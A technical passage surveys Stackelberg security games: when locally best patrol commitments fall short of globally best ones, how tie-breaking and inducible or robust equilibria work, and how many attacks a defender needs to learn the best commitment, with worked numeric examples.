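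The error is in the first step, where Ananthakrishnan and colleagues replace the locally best commitment with a conservative one. They say this is possible "without changing the principal's utility under best response", but they cite Haghtalab and colleagues, who show only that trimming wasted coverage does not lower the defender's payoff. Trimming therefore leaves the payoff of a globally best commitment unchanged, since no higher payoff is possible, but it can raise the payoff of a locally best one. For example, trimming (1, 1, 0, 0) to (2/3, 1, 0, 0) raises the payoff from −2 to 29/3.

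A locally best commitment that is not conservative, meaning that it wastes coverage, is still minimax, so the defender gets the global value after removing the wasted coverage. Before that, the defender gets less than the global value only if the wasted coverage keeps the attacker away from a target that the defender would rather see attacked.

A defender can look for this kind of waste without knowing the attacker's payoffs. It can reduce coverage one at a time at the targets he does not strike, and note when he switches targets.

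### Units that must cover a whole schedule

Trimming is not always possible. Suppose the defender has one unit that covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and cannot skip a target on its tour. Korzhyk and colleagues use this version of the game to show that a best commitment need not be a Nash strategy. The defender chooses only how often to send the unit to targets 1 and 2.

| Share of days at targets 1 and 2 | Attacker's best payoff | Attacker strikes | Defender expects |
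|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | target 1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 4.25 | target 1 | 9.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | target 1, under the tie rule | 9.5 |
| 0.51 | 3.49 | target 2 | −2.49 |
| 0.75 | 3.25 | target 2 | −2.25 |
| 1 | 3 | target 2 | −2 |

If p is the share, the defender expects 9 + p when p is at most 0.5 and p − 3 when it is larger. A defender who starts below 0.5 and makes small improvements ends up at 0.5, the best commitment. One who starts above 0.5 ends up at 1 and gets −2.

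When p = 1, the defender wastes coverage on target 1 but cannot withdraw it without also exposing target 2. The feasible coverage vectors are not downward-closed, so both halves of the earlier argument fail. The best commitment is not minimax, because it leaves the attacker a payoff of 3.5 when the defender could hold him to 3. The minimax coverage, p = 1, is locally but not globally best, and it is the defender's only Nash strategy.

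A locally best patrol can be worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large amount. If an attack on target 1 were worth 900 to the defender when uncovered and 901 when covered, p = 1 would still be locally best and still give the defender −2.

If the unit could skip targets, the defender could have it cover target 2 every day and target 1 on two days in three. The coverage would be (2/3, 1, 0, 0), worth 29/3. Covering both targets every day would still be locally best, as it is with two free units, but the defender could now get from there to a better patrol by trimming.

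Limits like those from air marshals' tours can also come from the way protection works. *Security games with protection externalities* (Gan, An and Vorobeychik, 2015) studies games in which a unit assigned to one target also protects neighbouring targets. If targets 1 and 2 were neighbours in this sense, a unit at either would protect both, and the defender would face the same two peaks.

According to *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018), an algorithm that Okamoto, Hazon and Sycara proposed in 2012 for a particular kind of network security game converges only to a local optimum.

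### A defender who cannot alternate between rosters

The second assumption, convexity, fails if the defender has to settle on one roster and keep it.

Suppose a defender must choose one of two arrangements for a whole season. The first lets it cover each of two targets up to half the time. The second lets it cover target 1 as much as it likes but never target 2. If the attacker hits an uncovered target, the attacker gains 10 at target 1 or 4 at target 2, and the defender loses 10 or 1 respectively. If the target is covered, both sides get 0.

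If the defender uses the first arrangement in full, the coverage is (0.5, 0.5). The attacker expects 5 at target 1 and 2 at target 2, so he strikes target 1 and the defender loses 5. To reduce this loss, the defender would have to cover target 1 more than half the time, which would leave target 2 uncovered. That is a large change, so (0.5, 0.5) is locally best. Under the second arrangement, the defender can cover target 1 at least 60 percent of the time. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender loses only 1.

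A defender who could alternate between the arrangements would not get stuck. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.49) would lower its loss to 4.9, and it could continue in the same direction to (5/7, 2/7). There the attacker is indifferent between the targets and the defender loses about 0.71.

The freedom to mix also makes the best commitment easier to compute. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) note in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that linear programming can solve one-shot commitment problems because the leader can mix.

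Wasted coverage is part of the problem here too, because the defender covers target 2 but the attacker does not strike it. The defender could drop that coverage without lowering its payoff, switch to the second arrangement at (0.5, 0), and then add coverage at target 1 in small steps.

More generally, if the feasible coverage vectors are downward-closed, a locally best commitment that is conservative earns the global value even when the defender cannot average its rosters. As the attacker's payoff falls, conservative commitments never reduce coverage at any target. Every conservative commitment on the way to the best one therefore covers each target no more than the best one does, so it is feasible. Being able to average rosters (convexity) matters only when the defender starts with wasted coverage.

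### When there is only one minimax coverage

Under the four assumptions, every locally best commitment is minimax, and so is every globally best one. If the game has only one minimax coverage, these commitments must all be the same, so every local optimum is global and the defender does not have to check for waste.

Theorem 3.10 of Korzhyk and colleagues applies to games where the units are interchangeable and each can guard any single target. The minimax coverage in these games is unique if, at every target, the attacker's payoff for striking when it is covered differs from his minimax payoff. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that the theorem removes the need for conservative commitments in such games.

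The proof compares the coverage each target needs with the coverage the defender has. Let E be the attacker's minimax payoff, and let u and v be his payoffs from attacking a target when it is uncovered and when it is covered.

1. Holding the attacker to E at a target takes coverage of at least (u − E)/(u − v), or none if u is already below E. Call this the target's minimum. Every minimax coverage gives each target at least its minimum.
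2. Every minimum is less than 1. The attacker can always get v by striking the target, so E is at least v. The condition says that they are not equal, so E is higher than v and the target does not need full coverage.
3. The minimums add up to at least the number of units. If they added up to less, the defender could cover every target slightly more than its minimum. The attacker would then get less than E everywhere, which is impossible because E is the lowest best payoff the defender can hold him to.
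4. A minimax coverage cannot add up to more than the number of units. The minimums already use all of them, so each target gets exactly its minimum and there is only one minimax coverage.

In the three-target example, E is 40/9 and the attacker gets 0 at any covered target, so the condition holds.

In the four-target game with two free units, E is 3, which is also the attacker's payoff at target 2 when it is covered. The minimum coverages are 2/3, 1, 0 and 0, so a third of a unit is left over. It cannot lower the attacker's payoff, because target 2 already has full coverage. The defender can put the spare third on any other target and still have a minimax coverage. Putting it on target 3 or 4 does no harm, but putting it on target 1 makes the attacker choose target 2.

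A slight change in the payoffs would not remove this problem. If the attacker got 2.9 or 3.1 instead of 3 at target 2 when it is covered, his minimax payoff would also become 2.9 or 3.1, and the defender would still have coverage to spare. The problem arises whenever the defender has to guard some target all the time and still has coverage left over.

This case is easier to rule out when the attacker gets the same payoff at every covered target, for example because capture is equally bad for him everywhere. To hold him to that payoff, the defender would have to cover every target all the time. The condition then fails only if the defender has at least as many units as there are targets, and with that many units the defender can cover everything and has little need for a model.

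The theorem also requires each unit to guard only one target. Suppose the single unit in the three-target example can cover either targets 1 and 2 on one tour or target 3, and may skip any target. The set of feasible coverage vectors is convex and downward-closed. The attacker's minimax payoff is 20/7, or about 2.86, which differs from the 0 he gets at covered targets, but the minimax coverage is not unique.

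| Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Attacker expects at 1, 2, 3 | Attacker strikes | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5/7, 5/7, 2/7) | 2.86, 2.29, 2.86 | target 3 | −4.29 |
| (5/7, 9/14, 2/7) | 2.86, 2.86, 2.86 | target 2 | −3.21 |

In the first row, the unit takes the tour on five days out of seven and never skips a target. This commitment is locally best because guarding target 3 more often, to reduce the loss there, would leave fewer days for the tour, and the attacker would switch to target 1. In the second row, the unit skips target 2 on one tour in ten, and the defender's loss falls by a quarter. This game has no decoy, and the defender loses from a successful attack on any target.

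A unique minimax coverage is sufficient for every local optimum to be global, but not necessary. In a zero-sum game, every minimax coverage gives the defender the same payoff, so it does not matter how many there are. The theorem also assumes a single type of attacker. With several types, a coverage that is minimax against one may not be minimax against another.

### When coverage barely reduces the damage

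The fourth assumption is that more coverage of the attacked target helps the defender. Suppose that in the three-target example a patrol at target 1 still catches the attacker but can't prevent the damage, so the defender loses 18 there either way. The attacker's payoffs don't change, so the best commitment is still (5/9, 4/9, 0), with which the defender loses 5.

If the defender guards target 3 every day, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender loses 18. Moving coverage to target 1 does not reduce this loss until coverage there reaches 0.2, when the attacker switches to target 2 under the tie rule. Always guarding target 3 is therefore locally best, although the defender loses more than three times as much as with the best commitment.

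The fourth assumption holds again if a patrol reduces the damage at target 1 even slightly, say from 18 to 17.99. Always guarding target 3 is then no longer locally best, because any shift of coverage to target 1 helps a little. But it still passes the approximate test of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, which allows a gain of up to ε per unit of distance. A change of total size δ moves at most δ/2 of coverage from target 3 to target 1, so it gains at most 0.01 × δ/2 = 0.005δ. Always guarding target 3 therefore passes for any ε of at least 0.005 and any radius below 0.4.

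The slope conditions in Proposition B.3 do not prevent this. They set a minimum for how fast the attacker's payoff falls as coverage increases, but the defender's payoff only has to rise, however slowly. For any fixed ε, some payoffs therefore let a very poor commitment pass the test. The proposition would not extend to approximate local optima even for conservative commitments. For example, a defender with no coverage anywhere would also lose 18 and would pass the test with ε = 0.01 and any radius below 0.2.

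If the defender's payoffs were linear with a minimum slope, the defender could move straight towards the conservative minimax coverage and gain at a rate proportional to how far the attacker was above his minimax payoff. Any commitment that passed the test with a small ε would therefore leave the attacker close to that payoff. The defender could still lose a lot through wasted coverage, as it does at (1, 1, 0, 0) in the decoy game, where the attacker gets exactly his minimax payoff.

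## Can the defender count on an indifferent attacker choosing the target it prefers?

The best coverage in the three-target example, (5/9, 4/9, 0), leaves the attacker indifferent between targets 1 and 2. Under the tie rule, he strikes target 2 and the defender gets −5, but the defender would get −8 if he struck target 1. If the defender moves 0.01 of coverage from target 2 to target 1, the attacker strictly prefers target 2 and the defender gets −5.09. If the defender instead moves 0.01 from target 1 to target 2, the attacker strictly prefers target 1 and the defender gets −8.18.

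Such ties are common at the best commitment. Guo, Gan and colleagues point out in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that algorithms that avoid putting too much or too little coverage on any target usually end in a tie. ORIGAMI deliberately equalises the attacker's payoffs.

### The usual defence of the tie rule

The usual defence of the rule is that the defender can move slightly away from the tie. In this example, a shift of 0.001 lowers its payoff by only 0.009. Under the opposite, unfavourable rule, the game would have no best commitment, because the defender could get as close to −5 as it liked but would get −8 at the tie.

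Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that the payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium form an interval. Its upper end is the leader's payoff under the favourable rule, and its lower end is the highest payoff the leader can approach under the unfavourable rule. In *generic* games, whose payoffs contain no special coincidences, the interval is a single number. In the three-target example that number is −5.

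Kiekintveld and colleagues brought the argument into security games in 2009. They wrote that the leader can "often" bring about the favourable outcome with a strategy very close to the equilibrium. According to Guo and colleagues, later researchers relied on this claim even for games with schedules, where nobody had checked it systematically.

The argument for favourable tie-breaking also applies only when there is a single defender. In *Multidefender Security Games*, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) study several agencies that each guard their own targets. Each agency would like an indifferent attacker to go elsewhere, so a rule that favours "the defender" has no clear meaning. In their models with identical targets, the attacker chooses at random among tied targets. The game between the agencies then sometimes has no Nash equilibrium. When it has one, every agency protects all its targets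 all the time, which is usually far more than would be best for the agencies together.

### A tie that the defender cannot break

Guo and colleagues give an example with one patrol unit and four targets in which the small step does not exist. The following payoffs reproduce all of their figures.

| | Attacker, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Defender, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
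| Target 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Targets 1, 3 and 4 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

If the unit could guard any single target, the best coverage would be (4/15, 3/15, 4/15, 4/15). All four targets would tie, and the defender could break the tie by covering target 2 slightly less and the others slightly more.

Now suppose the unit must follow one of four schedules: A covers targets 1 and 2, B covers target 3, C covers target 4, and D covers targets 2, 3 and 4. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender uses A, B and C a third of the time each. This covers every target a third of the time, so the attacker expects a payoff of 1 from any of them. Under the tie rule he strikes target 2, and the defender gets −1/3. If he strikes any other target, the defender gets −2/3.

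No small change makes him strictly prefer target 2:

- If the defender uses A less, targets 1 and 2 both lose coverage. Each lost point of coverage raises the attacker's payoff twice as much at target 1 as at target 2, so he goes to target 1.
- If it uses A more, it has fewer days for the other schedules, and he does better at target 3 or 4 than at target 2.
- If it uses A as often as before, it can only trade days among B, C and D. Trading between B and C exposes target 3 or 4, and using D adds coverage at target 2 but not at target 1.

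The defender can therefore secure at most −2/3 near this commitment. It can do better by using A and D half the time each, which covers target 2 every day and each of the others on half the days. The attacker then strikes target 1, 3 or 4, and the defender gets −1/2 whichever he chooses. Von Stengel and Zamir's interval for this game runs from −1/2 to −1/3.

### Inducible targets

A target is *inducible* if some commitment makes it the attacker's only best response. That commitment doesn't have to be good for the defender, because the defender can mix a little of it into the commitment it wants to use.

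In the three-target example, an attacker who faces a unit that always guards target 1 strictly prefers target 2, so target 2 is inducible. If the defender follows this bad plan on 1 percent of days and the best commitment on the other 99 percent, its coverage is (0.56, 0.44, 0). This breaks the tie in favour of target 2 and lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.04.

Guo and colleagues define the *utility guarantee* of a commitment as the highest payoff the defender can approach with commitments arbitrarily close to it, assuming that the attacker breaks any remaining ties against the defender. An *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium* uses the commitment with the highest utility guarantee, and it always exists.

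The full definition also covers targets that are always equally attractive to the attacker, such as two flights that always share a marshal and give the attacker the same payoffs. Neither is inducible on its own, so Guo and colleagues treat the two as a single choice and assume that the attacker picks the one worse for the defender.

To find the inducible equilibrium, they use a linear program to test whether each target is inducible. They then compute the best commitment for each inducible target and keep the best of these. In their tests on games with 50 to 400 targets, the procedure took almost the same time as computing a strong equilibrium.

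### When the two equilibria agree

If units may skip any target in their schedules and the attacked target has some coverage, a strong equilibrium is also inducible, because the defender can skip that target on a few patrols. This lowers its coverage slightly and leaves all other coverage unchanged, so the attacker strictly prefers it.

This step is impossible if the attacked target has no coverage to remove. Suppose that in the three-target example the attacker got 40/9 from target 3 instead of 4, and that the defender lost only 1 from an attack there. All three targets would tie at coverage (5/9, 4/9, 0), and the tie rule would send the attacker to target 3. The defender could not make him strictly prefer target 3, because it already uses its whole unit of coverage to hold him to 40/9 at the other two. It could secure only about −5, instead of the −1 it gets under the tie rule.

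Changing the 40/9 slightly in either direction would remove the conflict, and the same is true of the game with schedules A to D. To test whether a target is inducible, Guo and colleagues compute the largest margin by which the defender can make it better for the attacker than every other target. If the margin is positive, the target is inducible, and if it is negative, the attacker never strikes that target. The two equilibria can disagree only if the margin is exactly zero. Adding 0.01 to both of the attacker's payoffs at a target raises its margin by 0.01, so the margin is exactly zero only by coincidence.

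Coincidences of this kind can be hard to spot. In another example from Guo and colleagues, all the payoffs differ between targets.

| | Attacker, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Defender, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Target 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| Target 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| Target 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

The single unit covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. The defender wants to catch the attacker at target 2, but the attacker does best by attacking it only if the unit spends exactly half its days on the first three targets.

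| Share of days at targets 1, 2 and 3 | Attacker strikes | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | target 3 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | target 2, under the tie rule | 50 |
| 0.51 | target 1 | 0.02 |
| 9/14 | target 4, under the tie rule | 8.79 |

The strong equilibrium gives the defender 50, but the defender can secure only about 0 near it. The inducible equilibrium has a share of 9/14 and gives the defender 8.79, which the defender can secure by raising the share very slightly.

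The outcome depends on the attacker's payoff for hitting target 2 when it is uncovered. If that payoff were 2.1 instead of 2, he would strictly prefer target 2 at any share between about 0.474 and 0.524, and the defender could get very close to 52.4. If it were 1.9, he would never strike target 2, and the defender's best payoff would be 8.79. A defender who does not know the payoff to within 0.1 cannot tell these games apart, so the inducible commitment is the safer choice.

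### How often the strong equilibrium overstates the payoff

Guo and colleagues generated random games with identical units and fixed schedules. They counted how often the strong equilibrium's payoff was higher than its commitment could secure, and how often another commitment could secure more than that one. They ran 50 games for each of ten combinations of sizes, including these four.

| Targets | Units | Schedules | Targets per schedule | Payoff overstated | Another commitment secures more |
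|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 24 | 24 | 22% | 6% |
| 400 | 5 | 26 | 24 | 26% | 14% |
| 600 | 3 | 18 | 38 | 38% | 4% |
| 800 | 3 | 28 | 38 | 26% | 10% |

Across all ten combinations, the strong equilibrium overstated the defender's payoff in 18 to 38 percent of games, but another commitment could secure more in only 4 to 14 percent. So in most of the overstated cases, the defender had the right patrol but expected too high a payoff from it. An agency that relies on such a forecast when deciding how many units to buy may buy too few.

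The payoffs in these games were whole numbers from 0 to 5 for rewards and from −5 to 0 for penalties. With hundreds of targets and so few possible values, exact coincidences are bound to be frequent. If the payoffs came from a continuous range, a margin of exactly zero would have probability zero, so both rates would be zero. An agency that scores its targets on a short scale of whole numbers would face the same coincidences.

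### Is a randomised commitment ever stable?

Even when the defender can break the tie in its favour, its payoff is still discontinuous at the best commitment itself. Bulinski and colleagues call a strong equilibrium *unstable* if the follower has another best response that gives the leader strictly less. The equilibrium of the three-target example is unstable, because the defender can get −8 instead of −5, depending on how the attacker breaks the tie.

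They prove that when the leader's payoffs are drawn at random, the best commitment is either pure or unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure best commitment is also stable with probability one. This is compatible with von Stengel and Zamir's result, which concerns how much the leader can get, not whether the best commitment is safe.

Bulinski and colleagues mention security games as an application and warn against relying on the favourable tie rule there, but their theorem does not cover these games. It assumes that every entry of the leader's payoff table is drawn independently, whereas in a security game many entries have to be equal. In the three-target example, if the attacker strikes target 1, the defender loses 18 whether its unit is at target 2 or target 3. Games with such equalities have probability zero under the theorem's assumptions.

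Some security games do have stable mixed commitments. Suppose the defender in the three-target example has two units, and the attacker gets 5 at target 1 even when a patrol covers it. With coverage (1, 0.5, 0.5), the attacker strictly prefers target 1, and the defender gets 0, her highest payoff in the game. Coverage (1, 0.6, 0.4) gives the same result, so the best commitment is not unique. Neither the attacker's strict preference nor the lack of a unique best commitment depends on exact payoffs.

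The warning still applies whenever the best coverage leaves several targets tied. The equilibrium is then stable only if the defender's payoffs at the tied targets match. In the original three-target example, they would match only if the defender lost exactly 1.25 times as much at target 1 as at target 2, the same ratio as the attacker's gains. In zero-sum games the payoffs always match, so every strong equilibrium is stable.

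### How much margin to leave

A defender can protect itself by giving up a little of its payoff. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) consider a follower who may take any action that pays him less than δ below his best one. The leader assumes the follower will take whichever of these actions is worst for the leader, and chooses the commitment that does best on that assumption. This covers both a follower who misjudges the odds and a leader who is slightly wrong about the follower's payoffs.

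In the three-target example, the defender has to make target 2 better for the attacker than any other target by at least δ. For any δ up to 0.8, the defender loses least by covering target 2 with probability (8 − δ)/18 and spending the rest of the unit's time at target 1, which gives a loss of 5 + δ/2. At δ = 0.8, the coverage is (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the loss is 5.4. A defender who stays at (5/9, 4/9, 0) risks losing 8 for any δ above zero.

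Gan and colleagues also prove a general bound on the leader's loss from this protection. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and for each of the follower's actions the leader has a commitment that makes it better for the follower than every other action by at least Δ, then protecting against errors of up to δ lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ, for any δ smaller than Δ. The proof mixes in a small share of another commitment, as with (0.56, 0.44, 0), and needs the margin only for the action that the follower takes in the strong equilibrium. For the three-target example, the bound is 3.5δ, seven times the actual loss.

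The bound is most useful as a warning about small margins. In the game with the 100-point prize, suppose the attacker gets 2.1 from target 2. The two equilibria then agree, but the largest margin the defender can create for target 2 is 0.05. An attacker who might settle for 0.06 less than his best payoff could attack another target, whatever the defender commits to.

The defender cannot reliably replace the robust commitment with the strong equilibrium or with the cautious plan of maximising the worst case over all the follower's actions. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both fall short of the robust commitment by at least a quarter of the payoff range. Computing the robust commitment is NP-hard, even approximately. Gan and colleagues' exact method takes time that doubles with each additional follower action, so it is practical for a handful of targets but not for a flight network.

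## Can the defender find the best commitment without knowing the attacker's payoffs?

ORIGAMI and the linear programs need the attacker's payoffs, which a police force rarely knows. But the force does see where attacks happen, so it can commit to a coverage vector, wait for an attack, note the target and adjust the coverage. Researchers call each such step a query or a trial, and they count how many the defender needs because each one requires an attack.

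The number of rounds the defender needs to find the best commitment depends on the attacker's memory. An attacker who reacts only to the current commitment shows the defender a clear response each time, but one who reacts to the average of all past patrols responds more and more slowly.

### Mapping where the attacker switches

Joshua Letchford, Vincent Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala published the first method in 2009. The leader tries random commitments until it has found at least one in every best-response region. It then locates the borders between the regions by repeated halving and solves the usual linear programs to find the best commitment. Peng, Shen and colleagues point out in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) that the first step can be very slow. If a region takes up a millionth of the space of commitments, hitting it takes about a million random trials. The work in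 the second step grows with the leader's number of pure strategies, which in a security game is the number of ways to assign the units.

Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia removed this second problem in 2014 by searching among coverage vectors, which have only one entry per target. Peng and colleagues calculate that this method needs on the order of n^6.5 × L trials for n targets, where L is the number of binary digits needed to write each of the attacker's payoffs.

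Peng and colleagues cut this to n³ × L. For each target they keep an outer estimate that contains its region and an inner estimate that lies within it. The defender tests the corners of the outer estimate. If the attacker strikes the expected target at a corner, the inner estimate grows. If he strikes another target, the defender learns about that target's region instead. The search ends when the two estimates coincide.

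Peng and colleagues prove that in general leader-follower games, every method needs exponentially many trials in the worst case. An undiscovered region may lie in any corner of the unexplored space, and the number of corners grows exponentially with the size of the game.

### What each attack reveals in CLINCH

The earlier methods use an attack mainly to decide which region a commitment belongs to, while CLINCH, the algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues, uses it to decide which target needs more coverage. Let x* be the game's only conservative minimax coverage, which is also a best commitment. If the attacker strikes target 1 under some coverage x, his payoff there is his best payoff under x, so it is at least his minimax payoff. Under x*, his payoff at every target is at most his minimax payoff, so x* must cover target 1 at least as much as x does.

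Each attack therefore gives the defender a minimum for the coverage of one target. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with a minimum of 0 for every target.
2. Consider all feasible coverage vectors that respect the minimums, and commit to the centre of gravity of this set.
3. Observe the attack, and raise the minimum of the attacked target to the coverage it just had.
4. Lock any target whose minimum can no longer rise by more than a chosen small amount.
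5. Repeat until the attacker strikes a locked target. Its coverage is then almost as high as in x*, so his payoff is close to the minimax payoff.
6. Trim the waste. For each target in turn, find by repeated halving how far its coverage can fall before the attacker strikes it.

The centre of gravity is a good choice because any cut through it leaves at most about 63 percent of the set's volume. Branko Grünbaum proved this bound.

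In the three-target example, the first four trials look like this.

| Trial | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Attacker strikes | Minimums afterwards | Coverage left to assign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | target 1 | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0.44, 0.19, 0.19) | target 2 | (0.25, 0.19, 0) | 0.56 |
| 3 | (0.39, 0.33, 0.14) | target 1 | (0.39, 0.19, 0) | 0.42 |
| 4 | (0.50, 0.29, 0.11) | target 2 | (0.39, 0.29, 0) | 0.32 |

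The unassigned coverage shrinks by a quarter with every trial. After 17 trials it is below one percentage point, and the minimums are just below (5/9, 4/9, 0). The defender finds these minimums without knowing that the attacker values the targets at 10, 8 and 4.

The trimming in step 6 does little here, but it matters in games with spare units. In the game with the decoy, it would move the defender from a locally best commitment that wastes coverage to the best commitment.

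The defender uses its own payoffs only at the end, to choose which of the tied targets it prefers the attacker to hit. It then breaks the tie by covering that target slightly less. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that no region is too thin, which ensures that this is possible.

### How many attacks the defender needs

CLINCH finds x* to any fixed accuracy in a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of targets. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its last column shows only the power of n.

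| Method | Trials | Power of n for 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia | n^6.5 × L | 10 trillion |
| Peng and colleagues | n³ × L | 1 million |
| Haghtalab and colleagues, exact solution | n² × L | 10,000 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues, approximate solution | n × L | 100 |

Part of the gain comes from the minimums, which give more information per attack than a yes-or-no answer about one region. The rest comes from the structure of security games, in which x* lies in every nonempty region. One search is therefore enough, whereas earlier methods solve a separate problem for each target.

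No method can do much better. To describe the coverage of 100 targets to the nearest percentage point, the defender has to pick one of about 100 values for each target. From each attack, it learns only which of the 100 targets the attacker chose, so it needs about 100 attacks in the worst case. An agency could observe that many cases of smuggling or fare evasion, but not that many hijackings.

### Attackers who mislead the defender

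An attacker who expects to attack again has a reason to mislead the defender. Gan and colleagues (2019) show in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker can easily manipulate algorithms that learn the best commitment from his responses, by striking targets he does not prefer.

Suppose that in the first trial above the attacker strikes target 3, where he expects 3, instead of target 1, where he expects 7.5. The defender concludes that target 3 needs coverage of at least 0.25 and never revises this. Even if the attacker is honest from then on, the search ends near (0.44, 0.31, 0.25). He then expects 5.56 per attack instead of 4.44, so he recovers the 4.5 he gave up in a little over four attacks. The defender loses 6.25 instead of 5.

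Haghtalab and colleagues counter this by making the defender slow to react. They assume that the attacker discounts the future, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now. If the defender waits D rounds before reacting to each attack, a lie gains the attacker nothing during those rounds. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, everything he could gain afterward is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) today.

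With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 70 rounds, this is less than 0.01. The attacker will then never choose a target more than 0.01 worse for him than his best one. CLINCH can tolerate such small errors if the defender sets each new minimum slightly lower than before.

The defender would lose a lot of payoff by keeping the trial coverage in place during the 70-round wait after every trial. In a version called BatchedClinch, the defender spends each wait using the best coverage found so far. The algorithm searches in stages, halving the tolerated error each time. Its *regret*, the total payoff lost compared with using the best commitment from the start, grows roughly like n × (log T + 1/(1 − γ)) over T rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

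The defender can only choose the right delay if it knows how patient the attacker is. If it doesn't know, it can run several copies of CLINCH side by side, with the first acting every second round, the next every fourth, the next every eighth, and so on. The slow copies get honest answers, and the defender uses a coverage that agrees with as many of them as possible. This multiplies the regret by roughly log T.

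Other researchers change the assumptions about what the attacker sees or how he plans. In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023), the attacker does not observe the commitment but responds to forecasts that are right on average. For example, on days when he forecasts a patrol with probability 40 percent, a patrol comes about 40 percent of the time. The defender can still learn the best commitment by allowing for the attacker's forecasting errors.

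*Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) gives a less favourable result for repeated games in which both players choose a plan for the whole game and one knows less about the payoffs. In some of these games, the less informed player does not reach its average Stackelberg value in equilibrium, even though it can learn the payoffs from the other's behaviour. If it learns them from an outside signal instead, some equilibrium always gives it that value. Intelligence that the attacker cannot influence may therefore be more useful to a defender than the same facts inferred from his attacks.

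### A different attacker each day

If smugglers come on some days and thieves on others, the defender learns from an attack only what that day's attacker wanted. Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia studied this problem in 2015, letting an adversary pick the sequence of attackers. They compare the defender with one that knew the whole sequence in advance but had to use the same commitment every day. Their algorithm keeps the defender's regret, the amount by which its payoff falls short of the other's, low.

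That benchmark can be weak, because the best single commitment against both smugglers and thieves may work poorly against either. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025), the leader can do better by using information available before each round, such as the day's cargo volume. A fixed rule determines the follower's type from this information. The leader does not know the rule, but knows a set of candidates that includes it.

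The leader's total regret is then at most the *Littlestone dimension* of the class, however long the game lasts. This dimension is the number of wrong predictions that an opponent could force on the best possible learner. With eight candidate rules it is at most 3, because a learner who always predicts what most of the remaining rules predict eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. If the leader can lose at most 1 per round, it loses at most 3 in total from not knowing the rule. The result requires a class that contains the true rule, and a defender would need a way to find such a class.

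### An attacker who remembers every patrol

All these methods need an attacker who reacts to the current commitment within a reasonable time. An attacker who has studied patrols for years and weights old and new observations equally does not react that quickly. Game theorists call a learner *mean-based* if it almost always chooses actions that would have done well on average against everything it has seen. The simplest case is *fictitious play*, where the learner always best-responds to the average of its opponent's past actions.

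As in the coordination game, the defender has to change the average of past patrols to run a trial, and on day t one patrol counts for only 1/t of that average. To lower a target's share of the patrols from s to s′, the defender has to extend the history from t days to at least t × s/s′ days.

In the CLINCH search above, the coverage of target 3 falls by a quarter with each trial, so the history must grow by at least a third each time. The 17th trial needs a history about 100 times as long as the first did. If the first trial ended on day 10, the 17th could not happen before about day 1,000.

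In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show how to turn any trial-based method into one that works against a learner of this kind. The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of trials, and they construct games in which no leader can avoid this growth.

In these games the leader has M actions. The follower's best response to each is either a matching action, which gives the leader a positive payoff, or an alternative, which gives the leader nothing. The leader has to find out which of its actions the follower will match. The follower also has safe actions. Each gives him a payoff of 2/3 if the leader plays either of two particular actions, while the best response to a single leader action gives him 1.

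A mean-based follower therefore stays with a safe action until the leader has played one action about twice as often as any other. To test the next action, the leader has to play it more often than all the earlier ones. The proof allows for small errors and shows that the required count grows by a factor of at least 1.5 with each test, which compounds to about 640 million with 50 actions.

The difficulty comes from the follower's long memory. Brown and colleagues show that the leader can run its trials in a polynomial number of rounds if the follower performs well over every stretch of time, not just over the whole game, because he then has to react to recent changes. In the games with safe actions, the leader can also learn quickly if the follower has *no swap regret*, meaning that he would not have gained much by replacing one of his actions with another every time he used it.

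### Searching in small steps

The local search of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoids long trips by treating the average itself as the current position and moving it a little at a time. It repeats four operations:

- **Read the response.** The leader holds the average in place for a few rounds and notes the follower's most frequent action, since a mean-based follower may act partly at random.
- **Improve within a region.** It moves the average towards the best commitment that, as far as it knows, leaves the follower's response unchanged. If the response changes on the way, the leader steps back, locates the border and excludes everything beyond it. It stops when the remaining gain is below a threshold.
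- **Look for neighbours.** Near the best point of the region, it takes small random steps to find other regions. After finding one, it continues the search along the border with that region. Each border removes one dimension from the search, so the leader also finds very thin regions that random steps would miss.
- **Move on or stop.** If a neighbouring region pays noticeably more, the leader steps into it and starts again. Otherwise it keeps its current commitment.

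Suppose the defender in the three-target example has covered each target equally for 300 days. The attacker strikes target 1, so the defender guards it every day. After 50 days, average coverage reaches (3/7, 2/7, 2/7), and the attacker switches to target 2. The defender now knows this border, and the best point on its own side is (5/9, 4/9, 0), where it would lose 8.

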